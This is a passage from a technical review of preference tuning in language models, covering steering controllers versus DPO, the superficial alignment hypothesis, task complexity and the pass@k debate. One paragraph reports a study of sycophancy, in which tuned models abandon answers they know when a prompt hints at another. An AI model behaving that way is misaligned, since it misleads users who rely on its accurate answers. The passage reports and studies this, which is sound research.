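| BiPO | 82.0% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 78.0% |
| LoReFT | 83.0% | 52.1% | 89.9% | 77.3% | 47.1% | 67.5% |
| CAST, every position | 81.9% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 16.3% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| CAST, prompt only | 82.5% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% | 52.8% | 82.8% |
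| DPO with CAST, prompt only | 90.4% | 39.3% | 83.5% | 39.5% | 65.0% | 87.0% |

CAST comes close to DPO on summaries. With 512 posts per model, a win rate near 62% has a standard error of about two points, so the difference for GPT-J is negligible. But neither version of CAST matches DPO everywhere. Controlling every position of Llama 3 8B produced the document's answer in 82% of responses but never produced it alone, a side effect that the preference score does not show.

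Zhang and colleagues used finished DPO models as the reference, so they did not match training data or computing budgets. The table therefore shows that small controllers can reach similar scores, but not that they learn more efficiently or that DPO could not have done better. For the summaries, CAST used controllers whose output depends on the activations, so its success there is not evidence for a single fixed direction. BiPO, which learns fixed vectors, did much better than DPO on some ConFiQA measures and worse on both sets of summaries.

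The last row shows the results of training a controller on the starting model and then attaching it to the DPO model. Both summary win rates improved, so DPO had not captured all the gains available from such interventions. The choice of heads also matters, and the map does not always identify the best ones. In a separate test on ConFiQA with Llama 3 8B, controllers scored 62% to 66% on randomly chosen heads, 79% on heads chosen with the map, and 86% on heads chosen by an older method.

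### Fifty models trained to prefer one word

Training a model on even a trivial preference can affect more than the targeted behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used DPO to train 50 adapters for Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word from a list of four or five. They compared each adapted model with the original along a direction that they interpret as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track.

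They found this direction by generating 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the assistant had discovered the rule, they took the average representation after the word or mark that satisfies it and subtracted the average before it. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards high values along this direction also changed its behaviour on other tasks. It became less likely to stop and correct itself on mathematics problems, and it wrote shorter code with fewer comments.

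After DPO, the models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value on the axis rose from 21% to 36.2%, with an increase in 44 of the 50 models. In ordinary sentences that contained the word, the increase was about 25 times as large as for control words. Jiang and colleagues also asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names on 225 programming problems. The models wrote fewer lines and comments, which did not happen with control words.

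Using the word "accordion" shortens a program, which a fixed bonus for the word would not explain, so DPO evidently changed how the network processes the word in unrelated contexts. But the value axis can't account for most of the trained preference. The models chose the right word far more often than it ranked highest on the axis, and raising an option's value in the user's prompt did not make the original model choose it more.

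The pairwise loss may not have caused the change in value either. Jiang and colleagues did not use SFT to train comparison models to pick the same words, and they found that SFT on mathematics or science questions also raised the value of answers within the trained subject. The DPO experiments use one base model and one way of constructing the axis.

### Why a matching score does not make DPO a small change

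Two interventions can reach the same score through different changes inside the model. If a score depends on the sum of ten internal quantities, one method can raise each by one while another raises a single quantity by ten. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that something like this happens on ConFiQA, where DPO reorganised effects across many layers, while a few controllers reached a similar range of scores.

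The number of trained parameters is also a poor measure of how much a model changes. In the film-review task, where GPT-2 Large had to write positive text, CAST's controller had very few parameters but changed the output distribution nearly as much as DPO did. CAST reached DPO's reward with a divergence per token of about 0.0166, compared with 0.0183 for DPO. A low-rank change to the weights also need not produce a fixed shift in the activations. Jafari and colleagues show that their adapters have different effects in different contexts, because attention and later layers combine the changes with the current input.

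Narrow tasks also make a simple intervention look more effective than it might be elsewhere. ConFiQA always rewards trust in the document, and the film-review task always rewards positive sentiment, so roughly the same intervention helps on every input. Instruction following requires different changes for different prompts. For example, a vector that makes text lower-case would help when a user asks for lower case but make other responses worse.

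Low-dimensional control of instruction following is still possible in principle. One direction might strengthen a general tendency to follow stated constraints, while the frozen network computes what each constraint requires. That would depend on what the network could already do before tuning.

*DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, is the closest test on broad chat benchmarks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Preference data determines which features to adjust for a given kind of prompt, and the model's weights don't change. On two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-8B, the method improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and was competitive on AlpacaEval. This is evidence that steering can improve general chat, but the intervention varies with the prompt and the token, so it does not show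 that one direction, or a handful, would be enough.

Other evidence on steering is mixed. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* cites two evaluations in which prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering, but argues that steering is effective when the contrasting examples and the layer are chosen carefully. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) advises caution about equating a high-level behaviour with a single direction. A more direct test would be to train controllers of increasing size on the same general preference pairs as a full DPO run, with equal tuning effort for each, and compare them on IFBench and in human judgements. If the scores stopped rising at a small controller size and matched DPO's, broad instruction following would look low-dimensional, at least for that model and those pairs.

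## Whether the base model's representations set a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues found that controllers with at most 16,384 parameters can come close to DPO, so the base model must already have most of the abilities behind DPO's results. A stronger claim is that the base model also sets the best result preference tuning can reach. That could be true in three ways. The hidden representations may lack a distinction that the task requires. Tuning may supply too little information to build a skill that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Or the model may show the wanted behaviour so rarely that training never samples it.

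### Two contexts with the same hidden vector

Let *W* be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' output vectors, so that a last hidden representation *h* gives the next-token scores *Wh*. Suppose training can change only *W*. Two contexts with the same *h* then get the same next-token probabilities, whatever *W* is. Replacing *W* with a more complicated function of *h* would not change this, because equal inputs still give equal outputs.

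In an invented example, one user's sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover and another's has pink streaks. Both ask whether to throw it away. The answer should begin with "No" for the first user and "Yes" for the second, but the base model represents both prompts as the same vector, (1, 2). If these are the only two possible words, an output matrix that gives "No" a probability of 80% is right 80% of the time for the first user and 20% for the second. That averages 50%, as it would with any other matrix. DPO on one pair from each prompt would leave the odds unchanged, since any margin gained on one pair is lost on the other.

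Exact equality between two prompts' representations is an idealisation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely have different last-token representations in standard language models, and that training preserves this property. They found no two prompts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models.

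Representations that differ only slightly can still be a problem. If the two prompts had the representations (1, 2.01) and (1, 1.99), an output matrix could give each the right word 95% of the time only if the second coordinates of its vectors for "No" and "Yes" differed by about 300. In any other context, a change of 0.01 in the representation's second coordinate would then change the odds between the two words by a factor of about 20.

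A linear output layer may fail even when the vectors are widely separated. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 if the user asks whether the starter is alive and 0 if the user asks whether it is dead. The second is 1 if the starter is alive and 0 if it is dead. "Yes" is correct when the coordinates match. For any linear layer, the log-odds of "Yes" at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Correct answers require the first sum to be positive and the second negative, so no output matrix can answer all four questions correctly. One small extra layer would solve the problem.

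Even when training changes every weight, another limit is *D*, the number of coordinates in the model's final hidden vector *h*. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of log-probabilities with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most *D* + 1, and natural language may need more. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that this restricts the full distribution but not the top choice. If *D* is at least 2, a model can still put any token first and give it almost any probability.

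### What changes when all the weights train

Ordinary DPO changes *h*, which the argument's main premise treats as fixed. Earlier layers compute *h* from the text, and the gradient of the DPO loss passes back through *h* to their weights. The two sourdough prompts contain different words, so training can strengthen the computations that carry this difference to the last layer. For example, *h* may start at (1, 2) for both prompts and end at (1, 3) for one and (1, 1) for the other. The limit on tuning is then how far a short run with a small learning rate can move these vectors, which only experiments can show.

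In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a chat model's improvement survives when the features stay frozen. They trained only a change to the output matrix of the base Llama 2 models, so that the next-token probabilities matched those of Llama 2 Chat on the same text.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity score |
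|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
| Base with a new output matrix | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 |
| Base with a new output matrix | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 |

The new matrix eliminated all toxic and unsafe answers. By the paper's count, it recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and there the new matrix closed almost the whole gap. It did less well on later tokens. In a problem about pastries, the base model just added up three unit prices. With the new matrix, it worked through the purchases one at a time, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

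The chat models score higher in mathematics, so training the whole network evidently achieved more than this new readout of the old features. But the lower score doesn't prove that the base model's features lacked the necessary distinctions, because the features may have encoded them in a form that a linear layer cannot use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, where they see no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge as already present. The readout experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a pairwise loss, because it concerns Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF.

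Freezing most of a model's weights restricts it much less than freezing its features, because an adapter near the input changes what every later layer receives and so can change the final representations. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter made by copying the bottom layer of a network and training only the copy. On Qwen2.5-7B, it performed comparably to full fine-tuning.

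### Probes before and after tuning

A probe can test more directly whether a base model already separates good responses from bad ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trained linear probes to tell chosen responses from rejected ones at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at different stages of training. Probe accuracy was mostly similar before and after preference tuning, though slightly higher before tuning in the Llama models and slightly higher after it in the Gemma and Qwen models.

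Probe accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the training stage. It peaked above 75% on Nectar, a public preference dataset, but levelled off at around 60% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. A probe on Llama 2's activations reached 78% on Nectar, and the model cannot have memorised the labels because it came out before the dataset did.

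Small models could not use this information when asked to pick the better of two responses. Qwen 3 0.6B was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, on all three datasets that Galatolo and Beloucif tried. A probe on its activations, trained on 500 labelled pairs, was right 58%, 75% and 62% of the time. The activations therefore held information about response quality that the model's answers didn't reflect, and a little tuning could achieve a lot in that situation.

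The network can distinguish more than the probe shows. When Galatolo and Beloucif used the same 500 labels to train a classifier with small adapters inside the network, accuracy on Nectar rose from 75% to 86%, though it fell on the other two datasets. It is also uncertain what the probes detect. The difference between the groups disappeared when the labels were shuffled, which rules out chance, but the probes may be detecting length and style, which also tend to differ between chosen and rejected responses.

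Tuning can also hide distinctions that the base model had. PRISM is a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for its chosen and rejected responses differed clearly in the pretrained models, but much less or not at all in the standard tuned versions. The untuned model may therefore be the better starting point for learning preferences unlike those in the original tuning data.

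*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds a larger change in the other direction. It studies models that abandon an answer they know when the prompt hints at a different one. A probe on base-model activations could barely predict which prompts would sway the tuned model, scoring 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Tuning made the corresponding direction three to five times stronger and rotated it. Most of this happened during SFT, when the share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. Probe scores after SFT were almost the same as in the final model (0.755 and 0.759).

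These results are evidence against a strict ceiling of the first kind, because tuning alters representations, sometimes a great deal. But most of the change in the sycophancy result is attributed to SFT, so that result is weaker evidence about what a later pairwise stage can do.

### The same preference data on eight models

If pretraining limits what tuning can achieve, the same preference data should produce different results on different base models. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on eight models already trained with SFT. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO is the preference dataset of Tülu 3, and UltraMix is a smaller mixture they selected from five datasets using prompt ratings and reward model scores.

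| Model after SFT | Before DPO | DPO on TuluDPO | DPO on UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 |

The starting model largely determined the final score. The models' starting scores spanned 23 points, while TuluDPO added 1.3 to 4.3 points, and only the bottom two models swapped ranks. But weaker models did not reliably gain less. The weakest gained the most from TuluDPO, and the second weakest gained the least.

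UltraMix raised all of the scores above their TuluDPO levels, so those levels were not ceilings. The four models with seven or eight billion parameters gained another 1.7 to 2.5 points, and the four smaller ones gained 1.1 to 1.3. Larger models may make better use of better data, but Djuhera and colleagues also adjusted the mixture after seeing the Qwen and Llama models' results on these benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference.

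Only those two models had the same SFT data, so they give the cleanest comparison of base models. On MATH, TuluDPO raised Qwen from 36.2 to 43.1 and Llama from 12.1 to 22.7, still far below Qwen's starting score. UltraMix raised Qwen to 49.6 but Llama only to 23.6. A gain of about 11 points might be near the most that Llama can get from this kind of training. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs gave a model built on the same Llama base a similar gain on MATH, from 31.2 to 42.6, under a different test procedure. But all of these were short DPO runs on fixed data, and the limits of such runs could produce the same pattern even if the base model set no limit.

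SFT data also affect how much DPO can improve a model. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) found larger DPO gains when training started from instruction-tuned models, and recommended SFT before DPO for weaker base models. Researchers who compare only finished models can therefore attribute an effect of SFT to pretraining.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

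The idea that tuning supplies too little information to build new skills goes back to LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. Later work found that tuning a small share of the weights, or only writing a careful prompt, can also be enough.

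How well such methods work depends on the task. Chen, Perin and colleagues tested two of them on the base version of Llama 2 7B. A prompt with a few example answers reduced the toxicity score from 0.77 to zero without changing any weights, while SFT on LIMA's examples raised it to 0.86. In mathematics, the prompt raised accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9% and SFT raised it to 5.8%, both far below the chat model's 23.0%.

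Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few training examples. Performance on many tasks kept improving with more, so they considered the hypothesis incomplete. The disagreement was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capability" precisely enough to measure.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

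Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a quantity called task complexity. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that scores the outputs. Its complexity at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}$$

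A program that solves school mathematics problems 90% of the time would presumably have to be very long without access to a model, but with a good model it may need only a short prompt. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks have short programs once the program can use a pretrained model. The definition includes the target score, so it also fits the critics' finding. A few hundred bytes may be enough for 70% accuracy, while 95% requires far more.

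No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs, each of which gives an upper bound. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples on which they tune the model before using it, and some contain the weights of an adapter. The language model itself compresses the text and uses one bit for a token with probability one half, so a 200-token response whose tokens all have that probability takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Adapter weights take up to 16 bits each. The measured length includes the Python script but not the standard libraries or the search that found the program.

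One of the programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such programs, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. With about 150 kilobytes, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs added little.

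Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after all of post-training. The second column gives the length at which the pretrained model reached its best score.

| Model and task | Length needed before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | about 1 kilobyte |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 0.6 megabytes | about 1 kilobyte |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 3.1 megabytes | about 1 kilobyte |

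The paper's conclusion gives a figure of less than a kilobyte, but in its results extra length stops mattering much after 10,000 bits, which is 1.25 kilobytes.

The gigabyte figure is almost certainly far too high. It equals the size of a complete set of three billion 16-bit weights, trained on a dataset that compresses to about four megabytes. A program that repeated the training exactly from the compressed data would reach the same score and be less than a thousandth as long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this reasoning themselves against a claim that fine-tuning adds about one bit per parameter. Tuning cannot add more information than the data and the training procedure contain, however many weights change.

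The choice of training data also partly explains the fall to about a kilobyte. The developers of both models included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, so the weights already contained information that a program previously had to supply. Because post-training combined SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't show what DPO contributed.

### What a short program implies about a ceiling

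A short program shows that a model can easily reach a given score, but it sets no upper limit on what longer programs could score. A failed search is also weak evidence of a limit, since a better program may exist. For SmolLM3, the best program found for the pretrained model scored 58.4% on GSM8K, while the best for the post-trained model scored 82.8%. Treating the first figure as the base model's ceiling would have underestimated that ceiling by 24 points.

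The base model does limit what preference tuning can achieve on some tasks. If a model has to recall 10,000 random eight-digit telephone numbers that were not in its pretraining data, tuning has to supply about 33 kilobytes of information, and clever prompting cannot reduce that amount. The model cannot learn the numbers from preference pairs that never include them. The same is true of any fact the model can neither remember nor work out.

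Preference data may contain enough information to teach more general skills. The labels of 200,000 pairs contain at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, and the text of the responses contains much more. Even 25 kilobytes is far larger than the 545-byte program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. But the information must also be relevant to the skill, and counting bits cannot show whether it is. For example, a label that only distinguishes two tones of voice does not improve a model's mathematics.

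### The pass@k debate

The remaining possibility is that the base model can produce the right behaviour but rarely does. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. Averaging pass@k over two invented problems, one easy and one hard, shows why it can favour a worse model.

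| Model | Success per sample (easy, hard) | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50%, 2% | 26% | 64% | 99.7% |
| Tuned | 95%, 0% | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

The tuned model is much better for a user who wants one answer. But given 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems, while the tuned model solves only the easy one.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a crossover of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Zhang and colleagues, training raised pass@1 substantially, but the base models had higher pass@k at large *k*. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the usual interpretation that the base model already contains the correct reasoning paths and training makes it select them more reliably. The review also cites a proof that a family of training algorithms can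 make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. In practice, this limit applies whenever no correct answer appears among the samples a developer has the budget to draw.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the selection view with a small experiment. Reinforcement learning enabled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The base model solved all 29 when it was given 64 samples per problem. A single sample from the base model succeeded 23.5% of the time on these problems, so the result provides little evidence about problems with a success rate of one in a million.

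A high pass@k can also reflect lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of getting it within 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues report that such evaluations find expanded reasoning ability after training. This weakens the argument from pass@k most where wrong reasoning often leads to a correct answer.

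Others argue that researchers stopped training too early. ProRL, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites, claims in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a modest effect of this kind in its experiments. Short training mostly taught a model the required answer format. After 2,000 more training steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy regardless of formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But an increase in single-sample accuracy does not show that the base model was incapable of solving the newly solved problems.

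A more direct way to help a model solve harder problems is to show it part of a solution. GRPO reinforces only samples that score above their group's average, so a group in which every sample fails provides no reward signal. With eight samples per group, 57% of groups contain a success if the model's success rate is one in ten, but fewer than 1% do if it is one in a thousand. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples heavily to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve, then gives a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them until some attempts succeed. Training on the result improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the limit on these problems came at least partly from the training method.

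### Why this evidence transfers only partly to pairwise objectives

Reinforcement learning usually trains on the model's own samples, but offline DPO can train on responses the model would almost never write. A correct solution from a stronger model provides a training signal even if the policy's own success rate is near zero, so the argument about groups of failed samples does not apply. In this respect, offline DPO is more like the curriculum method than ordinary reinforcement learning.

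But the policy may still fail to learn to write such a solution, as Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment showed. Reinforcement learning with a correctness check doesn't have this loophole, because its reward depends on what the policy writes.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between reaching a promising point in a response and choosing the right continuation from there. Suppose a model starts a proof with the necessary first step in 1% of attempts and, when it does, finishes correctly half the time. Its success rate is 0.5%. If both responses in every training pair begin with that step, the DPO gradient terms for the shared opening cancel. Training might improve the finishing rate to 90%, but if the first step still appears in only 1% of attempts, the success rate rises only to 0.9%. Making the first step appear in half of all attempts would raise the success rate to 25%, even if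 the finishing rate stayed at 50%.

Online DPO is closer to reinforcement learning because the policy generates both responses. If it labels pairs by correctness, it needs both a correct and an incorrect sample for each prompt, so it has the same difficulty when the model almost always fails. The pass@k evidence should therefore apply better to online DPO, though the two methods still weight their samples differently.

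The rarity of good answers is probably a less common obstacle in chat than in mathematics, because a competent SFT model will write a good chat answer fairly often. Reweighting can make even a rare response common, so reliability can improve greatly without any new ability. Olmo 3's improvement on AIME 2025 after DPO could be a gain of this type, since the score is average accuracy per attempt. To check whether DPO added an ability or only made existing solutions more frequent, researchers would have to sample the SFT model many times on the problems that the DPO model newly solves, and examine the reasoning as well as the answers.
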